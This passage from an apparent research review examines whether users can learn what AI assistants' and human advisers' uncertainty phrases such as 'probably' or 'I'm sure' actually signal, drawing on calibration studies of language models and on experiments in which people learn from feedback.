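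The experiment has limits. Participants may not have read the slider as an even scale of probability, and the advisers had no reason to exaggerate, which may have made people less vigilant. A bias larger than 15 points might have been easier to notice. Even so, the bias was constant and participants had seen the relevant averages, so correcting for it should have been easier than in most everyday situations.

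### When "I'm sure" means more from one adviser than another

Of these experiments, the one in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2020) is the closest to learning uncertainty phrases. Forty-six people judged which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots. After each judgment, one of four advisers agreed or disagreed in a spoken sentence that began with "I'm sure" or "I think". Participants could then revise their answer and their confidence. They heard each adviser about 100 times.

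All four advisers said "I'm sure" half the time, but the phrase was more reliable from some than from others. "Calibrated" here means that an adviser was always right when they said "I'm sure."

| Adviser | Right after "I'm sure" | Right after "I think" |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, calibrated | 100% | 60% |
| Accurate, uncalibrated | 80% | 80% |
| Inaccurate, calibrated | 100% | 20% |
| Inaccurate, uncalibrated | 60% | 60% |

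Calibrated advisers influenced participants more, and the gap in influence between "I'm sure" and "I think" was also wider for these advisers (p = 0.003), as you would expect if people had learned that the choice of phrase meant more from some advisers than from others. But the effect was tiny. The phrase itself accounted for about 12% of the variation in influence, while its extra effect for calibrated advisers accounted for 0.4%.

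A general difference in trust could also explain some of this. If people give everything an adviser says half as much weight, the gap between that adviser's two phrases also halves. The evidence for reinterpretation would be stronger if "I think" had persuaded people less when it came from a calibrated adviser, because calibrated advisers were wrong more often when they said it, according to the table. But Pescetelli and Yeung found that, among participants who got feedback, calibration mainly affected the influence of "I'm sure". The experiment also does not test how people respond to someone who says "I'm sure" too readily, because every adviser used the two phrases equally often.

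Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the others got no feedback on individual answers. The extra effect of a calibrated adviser's wording was statistically reliable only in the group with feedback, but the difference between the groups was not statistically reliable. People without feedback can still learn something from how often an adviser agrees with them, especially when they feel sure of their own answer. This signal is weak because agreement varies less than accuracy. If a participant is right 70% of the time and errs independently of the advisers, an adviser who is right 80% of the time will agree with them on 62% of questions, and one who is right 60% of the time will agree on 54%.

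Agreement can also mislead people about an adviser's accuracy. In a second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung arranged for some advisers to share the participants' mistakes. Without feedback, participants rated the advisers who agreed with them as more competent and did not reliably distinguish accurate advisers from inaccurate ones, although the advisers' accuracy had a weak effect on participants' revised answers. Similarly, a user who never checks an assistant's answers may mostly learn how often it agrees with them.

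Other evidence suggests that people pay little attention to an adviser's exact wording. *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking* (Woo, 2025) reports five experiments in which people took limited notice of whether an adviser's expressions suited the kind of uncertainty in the situation. These experiments concern how well the wording fits the context rather than the adviser's record.

### Forecasters with regular readers

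People often assume that regular readers learn how to interpret a human forecaster's words. The most suggestive evidence on this comes from the stock market. Analysts' recommendations tend to be too favourable, particularly when the analyst's firm has ties to the bank that handled the company's share issue. In *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that large traders, mostly institutions, showed no unusual reaction to "buy" recommendations and sold shares on "hold", while small traders bought on "buy" and did nothing on "hold". Large traders also discounted positive recommendations more when the analyst's firm had such ties, but small traders made no such distinction.

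The large traders reinterpreted the words, but "buy" and "hold" are recommendations rather than probabilities. The traders may also have corrected for what they knew about analysts' incentives, without learning any individual analyst's habits.

Research on numerical forecasts comes closer to showing that people correct for an individual adviser's habitual errors. An analyst whose profit forecasts are always five cents too low is very useful to an investor who knows to add five cents. Hilary and Hsu, in *Analyst Forecast Consistency*, found that analysts with more consistent errors moved share prices more, and that consistency mattered more than accuracy. A summary by the CFA Institute (2013) puts the effect of consistency at two to four times that of accuracy. Investors who correct for predictable errors would produce this pattern, but share prices do not show what any one investor learned.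 Consistency also mattered more when institutions held more of the shares, so the effect may depend on professionals who have records to consult.

Weather forecasts are a better comparison for uncertainty phrases because the public sees the same expressions repeatedly. The US National Weather Service uses "likely" for a 60–70% chance of rain. Yet *How Likely is That Chance of Thunderstorms?*, which draws on 8,900 National Weather Service tweets and two public surveys, reports that people interpreted the service's common probability expressions very differently. Familiarity had evidently not led everyone to the same interpretation. But the surveys did not compare regular readers with new ones, and the meaning of "likely" here comes from an official rule rather than one forecaster's habit.

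Experience can also reduce trust without improving interpretation. In *Weathering Climate Change*, farmers used probabilistic forecasts to make decisions in games. After false alarms, they revised their beliefs about the forecasts' accuracy, made worse decisions in later rounds and were willing to pay less for a real forecasting service. But if forecasts are well calibrated, events given a 70% chance should fail to happen about three times in ten, so a false alarm alone is not a reason to discount the forecasts.

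None of these field studies follows the same readers over time to see whether they learn what one forecaster means by "likely", so they do not show whether people learn a human forecaster's uncertainty phrases any better than an AI's.

### The human baseline

People adjust well for how often an adviser is right, at least when they get clear feedback, and some professional investors discount recommendations they have reason to think are biased. Slight evidence also suggests that ordinary listeners give "I'm sure" more weight when the speaker uses it reliably. But people mostly take confidence at face value when checking it is hard or impossible. They mostly do so even with good feedback if two advisers are equally accurate and differ only in how sure they sound. So if users fail to correct for an AI adviser's over- or underconfidence, the reason may have nothing to do with its being an AI.

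## Do AI assistants use uncertainty phrases regularly enough to be learned?

The advisers in Stanciu and Fiser's experiment were over- or underconfident by the same amount throughout, and on average participants still failed to correct for it. An AI assistant may be less consistent than that, even between updates. Suppose the answers it marks "probably" are right 90% of the time in chemistry and 60% of the time in local history. A user who asks equally often about both and doesn't separate them will learn that "probably" means 75%, which is too low for chemistry and too high for local history.

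Researchers have tested how consistently the models behind AI assistants use uncertainty phrases, with each model at a fixed version. The tests don't involve users learning the phrases, so they show only how much a user could learn at best. A hedging pattern is easiest to learn if the phrases follow a sensible order, with "almost certain" marking more reliable answers than "possibly". A user could also get used to an odd order, but hardly to one that changes from subject to subject. If all assistants hedged alike, a user would only need to learn one assistant's pattern.

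### What a phrase means when someone asks

The simplest test is to ask models what number they would put on each phrase. Petridis and colleagues had 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, rate eleven expressions from 0 to 100, ten times each. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do in Mosteller and Youtz's pooled studies, and they agreed almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The models' average for "possible" was about 51, compared with 37 for people. They also rated "likely" and "unlikely" somewhat higher than people do.

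In another test, each model chose a phrase for a given number and later converted the phrase back into a number without seeing the original. The average error was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Four smaller models were off by more than 25 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time.

The larger models therefore define uncertainty phrases fairly consistently. Petridis and colleagues warn that a patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" may underestimate the risk, because models attach a higher number to the word than people do. But this follows only if a model uses the word as it defines it when answering questions. A model might define "probably" as 70% and still use it inconsistently, as a person can.

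Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested models in a setting somewhat closer to real use. They gave nine models 100 probability estimates for an event, such as a flood or a cancer diagnosis, as if another system had produced them. The models chose one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", to describe how likely the event was, and another, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain", to describe how sure the prediction was. For example, estimates clustered tightly around 70% make a surer prediction than estimates scattered widely around it.

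GPT-5.4 always gave the same phrases for the same input. For likelihood, it scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure of whether stronger phrases go with higher numbers, and its choices were on average only 8 points from the values experts attach to the phrases. The subject, such as a flood or a night hike to see the northern lights, made almost no difference. The other models matched stronger phrases to higher numbers less reliably, and a small DeepSeek model scored 0.18. For phrases about how sure the prediction was, even GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37, or 0.57 with a different measure of spread. The models mostly chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain", and stating the exact figures in the prompt didn't help.

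GPT-5.4 thus has sharp thresholds between uncertainty phrases when someone gives it a probability. When it answers a factual question, it has to judge for itself how likely its answer is to be correct, so its choice of phrase can only be as accurate as that judgement.

### Fitting a number to each phrase

To find out what phrases mean in actual answers, researchers have to check whether the answers that use them are right. Duan and colleagues presented a method for this, called VOCAL, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It gives each phrase a number *c* between 0 and 1 and adjusts the numbers until they match the model's record of right and wrong answers as closely as possible.

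For an answer with one phrase, the penalty is −log *c* if the answer is right and −log(1 − *c*) if it is wrong. When *c* is high, the penalty is therefore small for a right answer and large for a wrong one. If a phrase appears in ten answers and seven are right, the total penalty is about 7.6 when *c* is 0.9 and 6.1 when *c* is 0.7, which is the minimum. So the best *c* for a phrase that appears alone is the share of right answers. When an answer contains several phrases, VOCAL averages their *c* values, much as people do when they read two such phrases together.

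Rare phrases are a problem, because a phrase that appears twice could easily get a 0 or a 1 by chance. VOCAL therefore adds a small penalty when similar phrases have very different numbers:

penalty = *γ* × Σ similarity(*i*, *j*) × (*cᵢ* − *cⱼ*)²

Here *γ* is the strength of the penalty, which Duan and colleagues fix at 0.005. They measure similarity by how many three-item sequences two phrases share. The items are presumably letters, since most of the phrases are shorter than three words. This measure is a crude guide to meaning, since "likely" scores as more similar to "unlikely" (0.67) than to "very likely" (0.44). The method may therefore pull a rare phrase towards its opposite.

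Duan and colleagues fitted the numbers on 300 questions from each of several datasets. The table shows some results for GPT-4o on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, next to average human readings of the same phrases.

| Phrase | Human reading | Fitted score for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| "absolutely certain" | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| "sure" | 0.830 | 0.839 |
| "I think" | 0.630 | 0.710 |
| "almost certain" | 0.920 | 0.677 |
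| "think" | 0.490 | 0.645 |
| "very likely" | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| "likely" | 0.655 | 0.000 |

If these scores are right, the order of confidence these phrases suggest is misleading. "I think" would be a better reason to trust an answer than "almost certain", and "very likely" would be a reason to doubt it.

However, the gap between "I think" and "almost certain" is only about 3 points, which is far too small to rely on. The table gives no counts for individual phrases, but even if each of the two had appeared in 150 of the 300 answers, the margin of error on the difference would be about 10 points. Duan and colleagues would have needed roughly 1,500 answers with each phrase to shrink it to 3 points. The table also lists "I think" and "think" as separate phrases, and their scores differ by twice as much as those of "I think" and "almost certain", which also suggests that the scores are noisy.

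The low score of "very likely" is harder to attribute to chance. About 20 answers with each phrase would be enough to distinguish it from "I think" if the scores were plain success rates, but they probably aren't. All eleven scores in the full table are whole multiples of 1/31, and they run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, as they would if someone had stretched them to fill the scale. If they were plain success rates, the 0 for "likely" would mean that GPT-4o got every "likely" answer wrong. Stretching keeps the order of the phrases but exaggerates the differences between their scores.

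The prompt may also have made the pattern less natural, because it gave GPT-4o a list of uncertainty phrases and told it to use them in its answers. GPT-4o is also an old model, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The table is better read as an example of what a misleading order could look like than as a guide to any assistant in use now.

Better evidence that there is something to learn comes from how well the fitted numbers predict mistakes on new questions. Duan and colleagues measured how often a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, where 50% is chance. For GPT-4o on school maths problems, this was 41% with the human readings, so wrong answers tended to score slightly higher than right ones. With the fitted numbers it rose to around 60%. The improvement is real but modest, and it took a lot of data. In a test of how many examples the method needs, the figure was about 52%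 after 100 answers and 60% after 500. A user would have to check and remember all 500 answers to do as well.

### The subject often matters more than the phrase

Most such studies test one set of questions at a time, but people ask an assistant about many subjects. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* tests whether a phrase's success rate carries over from one dataset to another, using seven models from 2024 and seven datasets that include maths, medicine and law. Predictions based on each phrase's record in one dataset were off by about 8 points on average for new questions from the same dataset, and by 18 for questions from a different one.

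For comparison, the models also gave their confidence as a number. Taking that number at face value gave an average error of 17 points. Learning a model's phrases within one subject was therefore more accurate than trusting its numbers, but that advantage disappeared when the subject changed. For GPT-4o, however, the numbers were slightly more accurate than the phrases even within one subject.

The order of the phrases hardly carried over from one subject to another either. A rank correlation of 1 means that two subjects put the phrases in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The average across the seven models was 0.21, and the best model reached only 0.37. Rare phrases are probably not the main reason, because the average was still 0.21 among phrases that appeared at least 100 times. A phrase's success rate tended to be higher in easier subjects, and its correlation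 with the model's overall success rate was 0.76.

Liu and Cohan studied newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They told 13 models to hedge when uncertain, with no more than one uncertainty phrase per sentence, and tested them on 11 datasets. They then compared the phrases with each model's internal confidence, which they estimated from the consistency of its answers.

Most of the stable order in Liu and Cohan's results came from the difference between hedging and not hedging, because they counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. With it included, the rank correlation between datasets was at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. When they left it out, the correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.33 for GPT-5 and from 0.76 to 0.03 for Gemini 3 Flash. Two models kept a strong order without it, Qwen3-1.7B (0.78) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.80), so some regularity among the phrases themselves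 is possible.

Their figures for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, show how much the subject matters. Each figure is the model's average internal confidence in sentences containing the phrase.

| Phrase | Obscure facts (PopQA) | Hard facts (SimpleQA) | Mixed exams (MMLU) | Science exams (SciQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "probably" | 66% | 58% | 94% | 96% |
| "likely" | 63% | 57% | 92% | 96% |
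| "might" | 55% | 61% | 87% | 86% |
| "possibly" | 50% | 50% | 85% | 86% |

Within each column, the phrases fall roughly in the order a reader would expect, apart from "might" on SimpleQA. But the model's confidence is much higher when it says "possibly" in a science exam than when it says "probably" about an obscure film director. A user who had learned its phrases from science questions would trust it far too much on the other questions. Across all 11 datasets, the figure for "possibly" ranges from 24% to 89%.

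These measures track consistency, not truth, and a model can consistently repeat the same mistake. However, the internal confidence behind a phrase tended to be higher on datasets where the model was right more often, with a correlation above 0.6 for several models. This agrees with the earlier finding about success rates.

Some models varied less. When Liu and Cohan used a phrase's average confidence in one dataset to predict the confidence of sentences in another, the predictions were off by 26 points for GPT-5 but only 12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's error was lower because its phrases all went with nearly the same level of confidence within a dataset, which also left users little to learn from them. In general, larger models used phrases more consistently across subjects, but their phrases differed less from one another in the confidence they expressed.

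### Other languages

A person who uses an assistant in two languages may have to learn what its uncertainty phrases mean in each one. Terranova and colleagues tested 23 open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. They used native speakers' ratings to convert the models' hedges into probabilities. The models were best calibrated in English, averaged over hedged answers and several other measures of confidence, and the difference was statistically reliable for every language except French. The models also answered more questions correctly in English, but calibration still varied by language after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

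Readers also differed by language. Japanese speakers gave the most confident expressions lower probabilities than any other group, and Italian and Hindi speakers gave the least confident ones higher probabilities. No language had more than ten raters, so a few unusual people could have affected the results. GPT-5 mini also wrote the expressions separately in each language, so its Italian hedges may have been stronger than its Japanese ones.

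Terranova and colleagues measured overall calibration and did not compare individual phrases across languages. It is still unknown whether a model that ranks "probably" above "might" in English ranks their German equivalents the same way. The models they tested were also smaller than those behind the main commercial assistants, which may handle other languages better.

### How much models differ

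Models give fairly similar answers when asked what uncertainty phrases mean, and they also use the phrases in partly similar ways. Duan and colleagues fitted VOCAL's numbers to one model's answers to science questions and used them to predict another model's mistakes. A right answer then scored higher than a wrong one 60–72% of the time, depending on the pair of models. Some of what a user learned from one assistant would therefore carry over to another.

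But models differ greatly in how well their hedging distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, trained a small program on human ratings to judge how confident an answer sounds. They then asked a range of models the hard factual questions in SimpleQA, once without extra instructions and once with an instruction to hedge when unsure. The table shows how often a right answer sounded more confident than a wrong one, with refusals counted as having no confidence.

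| Model | Plain question | Told to hedge when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 53% |
| GPT-5 mini | 76% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 82% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% | 57% |

When asked plain questions, GPT-5 sounded no surer when it was right than when it was wrong, while the smaller GPT-5 mini gave a useful signal. Someone who had learned to take GPT-5 mini's hedges seriously would have been wrong to do the same with GPT-5, even though both are OpenAI models with almost the same name. The scores depend on how people ordinarily read the phrases, so a user who learned an unusual pattern could in principle have learned more from GPT-5's hedges than its score suggests. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the ranking may well be different now.

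The instruction to hedge changed the pattern too, especially for Claude Sonnet 4. Tao and colleagues also found that GPT-5 hedged more accurately when it reasoned at length before answering. Users who change such settings may therefore need to interpret a model's hedges differently, even when its version stays the same.

Instructions don't always make the phrases more distinct. Liu and Cohan told four models that they had excellent awareness of their own uncertainty, which earlier work had found to bring hedges closer to human usage. The levels of confidence behind different phrases moved closer together in all four models. A company that gives its assistant a hidden instruction like this could make the hedges look more sensible to new users, but regular users would have smaller differences between phrases to learn.

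### What a perfectly attentive user could learn

For most of the models in these studies, even a user who checked every answer and remembered every result would do badly to learn one meaning of "probably" for all subjects. For Qwen3-32B, the confidence behind "probably" is 38 points higher on science exams than on hard factual questions. Within a subject, confidence is only 8 to 16 points higher for "probably" than for "possibly".

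Users would do better to learn roughly how reliable each assistant is in each subject, and then adjust a little for the phrase. The most dependable distinction is between hedged and unhedged statements, but even that needs checking. In GPT-5's answers to science questions, Liu and Cohan found that average internal confidence was lower for unhedged sentences (74%) than for those with "most likely" (81%).

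A user would have to check an unrealistic number of answers to learn a finer pattern, such as how often answers with each phrase are correct in each subject. With ten phrases and five subjects, the user would have 50 success rates to learn. Checking 30 answers for each would take 1,500 answers, and the margin of error around a success rate of 70% would still be 16 percentage points. To learn only how hedged and unhedged answers differ in the same five subjects, the user would need 300.

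Some assistants give users less to learn from than this. If a model hedges as uninformatively as GPT-5 did on plain factual questions, even a user with perfect memory may learn very little beyond its overall success rate. Real conversations also don't come with labels such as "obscure facts" or "science exams", so users would have to work out where one subject ends and the next begins.

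## Can people learn to reinterpret an AI's confidence through experience?

Even if an assistant used uncertainty phrases with perfect consistency, its users would still have to learn the pattern. Most experiments on this learning test how people respond to an AI that gives its confidence as a percentage, so they are only indirect evidence about phrases. Their results seem to conflict. In one experiment, most people learned to correct for an overconfident AI within 50 rounds. In another, about three-quarters of participants did not notice that the AI was overconfident.

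### Fifty rounds with immediate feedback

The clearest evidence that people can learn comes from an experiment with 200 participants in *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026). Participants watched moving coloured dots for one second, then saw an AI's answer to which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence, rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right, found out immediately, and earned one cent for each correct judgement. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so participants could beat chance only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

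Li and Steyvers assigned each participant to one of four patterns of AI confidence. The AI was right half the time in all four. The table shows the AI's typical confidence for each pattern and how often participants judged the AI correctly.

| Pattern | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Accuracy, rounds 1–10 | Accuracy, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
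| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Participants with the overconfident AI became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Between the first ten rounds and the last ten, the share of wrong answers they accepted fell from 62% to 19%, while the share of right answers they accepted rose from about 72% (calculated from their overall accuracy) to 92%. If they had only become more suspicious, they would have accepted fewer right answers too.

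The reversed pattern was much harder to learn. Participants began below chance because they trusted high confidence, which here signaled error. Li and Steyvers classed people as non-learners if they correctly judged no more than 60% of the last 20 answers. By this standard, 44% of the reversed group failed to learn, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

All four patterns were far clearer than those of real assistants. Someone who knew the pattern perfectly could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. With the overconfident AI, this only required accepting answers with a confidence of 80% or more and rejecting the rest. In the three patterns that weren't reversed, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one more than 99% of the time. For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the comparable figures in Tao and colleagues' tests were between 50% and 82%, so users of those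 models would be able to learn much less from each answer.

### How the learning works

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which a person has two adjustable beliefs about the AI. *Baseline trust*, *b*, is how far the person trusts the AI regardless of its stated confidence. *Confidence sensitivity*, *w*, is how much difference the stated confidence makes. The person combines them like this:

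log odds of perceived accuracy = *b* + *w* × log odds of stated confidence

The log odds of a probability *p* are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). They are 0 for 50%, about 0.405 for 60% and about 2.2 for 90%. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes every percentage at face value. A lower *b* reduces the perceived accuracy at every level of confidence. A higher *w* increases the contrast between high and low confidence, and a negative *w* means the person treats higher confidence as a sign of lower accuracy.

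In the overconfident group, *b* started at 0.62 on average and *w* at roughly 0.55, so participants read a stated 60% as about 70% (log odds of 0.62 + 0.55 × 0.405 = 0.84). After 50 rounds, *b* had fallen to −1.9 and *w* had risen to roughly 2.8, so they read the same 60% as about 32% (log odds of −1.9 + 2.8 × 0.405 = −0.77).

The next table shows the same calculation for other percentages. The last column follows from how Li and Steyvers generated the AI's confidence. The readings are approximate because they use average values of *b* and *w*, and individuals differed.

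| Stated confidence | Reading at the start | Reading after 50 rounds | How often the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 13% | under 1% |
| 60% | 70% | 32% | 1% |
| 70% | 75% | 62% | 26% |
| 80% | 80% | 88% | 95% |
| 90% | 86% | 99% | over 99% |

Participants lowered their estimate of how often the AI was right when it stated 60% confidence, and raised their estimate for 90%. Both changes were in the right direction, whereas a mere loss of trust would have lowered both estimates. But participants still thought the AI was more likely right than wrong when it stated 70%, although it was wrong about three times in four at that level.

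The model also describes how each answer changes the two beliefs. It uses the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard account of learning in which people adjust in proportion to how wrong their prediction was. Here *v* is the person's perceived accuracy before the feedback, and the outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong:

new *b* = *b* + *α_b* × (outcome − *v*)

new *w* = *w* + *α_w* × (outcome − *v*) × log odds of stated confidence

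The learning rates *α_b* and *α_w* set how strongly a person reacts, and each has one value for right answers and another for wrong ones. Suppose a new participant, who reads 80% confidence as 80%, sees the overconfident AI make a mistake at that level. The prediction error is −0.8. With this group's average learning rates for wrong answers (0.46 for *b* and 0.05 for *w*), *b* falls from 0.62 to 0.25 and *w* hardly changes. The participant now reads 80% as 72%, and reads 50% as 56% instead of 65%, even though the AI hasn't yet given an answer at 50%.

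Right answers mostly changed sensitivity. If the same new participant sees the AI get an answer right at 90%, the average learning rates for right answers (0.29 and 0.55) raise sensitivity, *w*, from 0.55 to 0.72, and the participant then reads the AI's 90% as 90% instead of 86%. So participants learned from mistakes to trust this AI less overall, and from successes at high confidence to take its highest percentages seriously. The pattern was reversed in the underconfident group, where right answers mainly raised baseline trust and wrong answers mainly raised sensitivity. Li and Steyvers conclude that people learn most from the feedback that is most informative about the AI's particular pattern.

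In the model's estimates for the reversed group, learners brought *w* down to −2.15 on average, so they had learned to read the scale in reverse. Non-learners ended at 0.01, which means they had stopped paying attention to the AI's confidence. Learners and non-learners adjusted their baseline trust at similar rates, but when the AI was wrong, learners changed their sensitivity about 30 times as fast as non-learners did.

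The model matched 75% of individual judgements, where guessing would match 50%. That is accurate enough to describe how participants learned on average, but it leaves much individual behaviour unexplained. Li and Steyvers also point out that the experiment lasted a single session, which took about nine minutes, and that participants could not check the AI's answers themselves.

### Does feedback explain why others fail to notice?

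An earlier study found much less learning. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants made a first guess, saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

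After ten practice photographs without feedback, participants said whether the AI's confidence was too low, about right or too high. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident AI answered correctly, and most of the others thought its confidence was about right.

A second experiment, with another 126 people, added support during the practice. Participants first read a statement that the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, then got feedback after each photograph and a summary of overall accuracy at the end. This time 76% recognised the underconfidence and 74% recognised the overconfidence.

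All participants then judged 30 more photographs without feedback. The table shows how often they adopted the AI's advice, and how many percentage points more accurate their final choices were than their first guesses.

| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted, no support | Advice adopted, with support | Accuracy gain, no support | Accuracy gain, with support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 45% | 6.5 | 7.0 |
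| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 59% | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 46% | 7.2 | 8.0 |

Recognising the problem hardly improved people's decisions. All three AIs were equally accurate, so participants who corrected properly for their AI's bias should have adopted its advice about as often as those with the calibrated AI. But those who learned that their AI was overconfident overcorrected and adopted its advice much less often. Those who learned that their AI was underconfident should have adopted its advice more, but they barely did. With support, both miscalibrated groups also came to trust the accuracy of the AI's predictions less than the calibrated group did. They seem to have taken "miscalibrated" as a reason to distrust the AI in general, rather than to add or subtract ten points from its stated confidence.

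The lack of feedback is an obvious explanation for why participants in the first experiment failed to notice. They could only compare the AI's answers with their own guesses, and people who did the task alone were right just 65% of the time. But the second experiment can't show that feedback solves the problem, because it both gave participants feedback and told them the answer.

Participants could not have learned much from feedback on ten photographs, because an AI that was right 80% of the time would still get seven or fewer right in about a third of such practice sessions. They probably recognised the overconfidence mainly because they had read about it. In Li and Steyvers' experiment, people had five times as many rounds, and the AI's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly.

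Even extensive feedback does not guarantee that people will learn to use an AI's confidence well. *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) reports an experiment in which 135 people identified distorted pictures with help from one of three AI classifiers. They saw the right answer after each of 192 pictures. Some participants also saw the AI's confidence, shown as darker or lighter shades of green. Seeing it raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the most accurate classifier but lowered them by 23% with the least accurate one.

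The least accurate classifier was also the worst calibrated, and Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that its confidence misled people. They can't separate this effect from that of its low accuracy, and they did not report whether the harm shrank as participants gained experience. But people evidently did not learn to discount the misleading confidence completely within 192 rounds of feedback.

Stanciu and Fiser's experiment with human advisers suggests the same. Participants had 120 rounds of feedback and still failed, on average, to correct for overconfidence. The use of human advisers rather than an AI may matter less than other differences from Li and Steyvers' experiment. Stanciu and Fiser's participants watched the advisers without having to judge each answer, whereas Li and Steyvers' participants had to judge every answer and earned their cent only if they were right. People who took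 the overconfident AI at face value also did barely better than chance, which gave them a strong reason to change. Stanciu and Fiser's participants had no such obvious reason to correct for a 15-point bias in one of two equally accurate advisers.

So feedback is probably necessary for learning a pattern like this, but people also seem to need enough rounds, a clear difference between right and wrong answers, and a reason to care. In a more natural task, described in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), some participants who used an AI's uncertainty information to decide what to check reported that its certainty did not always match the quality of its answers. They trusted that information less and became less willing to base their decisions on it, rather than learning to correct for the mismatch.

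### How a few confident mistakes affect later answers

Li and Steyvers' AIs kept to one pattern throughout. In an older experiment, *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when an AI whose confidence is usually informative makes a short run of confident mistakes. People judged whether the AI's answers to 60 invented questions were right. For each answer, they saw the AI's confidence as a percentage, bet up to ten cents on their judgement, and then learned the result. For one group, the confidence was informative throughout. For another, answers 11 to 15 were all wrong but came with confidence of 70% or more, after which the confidence became informative again.

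These five confident mistakes had a lasting effect. Participants who saw them later bet about 5 cents per answer, compared with 7 cents in the group that saw no such mistakes, and judged correctly 78% of the time rather than 89%. Bets fell much less when the five answers were instead correct but given with low confidence. Those participants still earned only 4.2 cents per answer, compared with 5.2 for the group that saw neither kind of answer and 4.0 for the group that saw confident mistakes.

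Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident mistakes. A single mistake caused no reliable drop in bets, but three lowered them by 0.8 cents and five by 1.4. Participants who had seen five were still betting 5.3 cents on the last 20 answers, compared with 6.8 for those who had seen none. Yet by then their judgements of whether the AI was right were almost as accurate (90% correct, compared with 92%). Because participants bet on their own judgements of whether the AI was right or wrong, the lower bets show that they had become less sure how to interpret it, not necessarily that they expected more mistakes.

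This persistence is hard to explain with Li and Steyvers' model, in which each new answer partly overwrites the effect of earlier ones. At a learning rate of 0.3, within the range they estimated for baseline trust, less than a tenth of a mistake's effect on that trust should remain after 45 more answers. Participants seem to give a run of confident mistakes more weight than that. This may be sensible, since an AI that has gone wrong once without warning could do so again.

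The distrust also spread, though less strongly, to other kinds of question. In another version, participants saw a mixture of trivia and maths questions, and the AI made confident mistakes on only one kind. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that kind and by 0.53 cents on the other.

### Experiments with phrases

Some experiments have tested repeated exposure to an AI's uncertainty phrases. In the one closest to this question, *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, January 2024), people played a trivia game about the capitals of little-known countries with an AI called Marvin. Marvin began its answers with phrases such as "I'm certain it's" or "I'm not certain, but maybe". Players could rely on an answer, which won a point if it was right and lost one if it was wrong, or say they would look it up, which scored nothing. They played 50 rounds with feedback, and half of Marvin's answers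 were wrong.

Each of the three groups had 25 players. In the calibrated group, Marvin's confident phrases always came with right answers and hedges with wrong ones. These players relied on 94% of confident answers and 7% of hedged ones in the early rounds, and on 99% and nearly 1% after about 20 rounds. They had learned that the phrases were even more informative than they had assumed.

In the overconfident group, Marvin gave five wrong answers with confident phrases during the first 20 rounds. Zhou and colleagues found that players did not fully recover when the phrases became reliable again. They made the right choice 86% of the time in the last 30 rounds, compared with 98% for both the calibrated group and players who had instead seen five right answers with hedges. As with percentages, confident mistakes did more lasting damage than needless hedges.

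The confident mistakes also made players rely more on hedged answers, although Marvin's hedged answers were always wrong. They relied on 9% of them, compared with 3% in a comparison group. A general loss of trust would have had the opposite effect. Instead, players distinguished less between confident and hedged phrases, which in Li and Steyvers' terms is a fall in confidence sensitivity. But both the difference and the groups were small.

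The experiment did not require players to learn an unusual use of any phrase. Marvin's phrases fell into two broad classes, and apart from the five exceptions, the phrases in both classes meant roughly what players expected. Zhou and colleagues left out phrases of moderate confidence, such as "I believe", which are the most open to different readings.

The same team tested moderate phrases later in 2024 in *Rel-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024). Fifty people played a similar game with two AI agents. Both agents used the same 20 moderate openings, such as "I'm pretty sure it's", but one also used ten very confident openings and the other used ten hedges. Players saw only the openings, not the answers.

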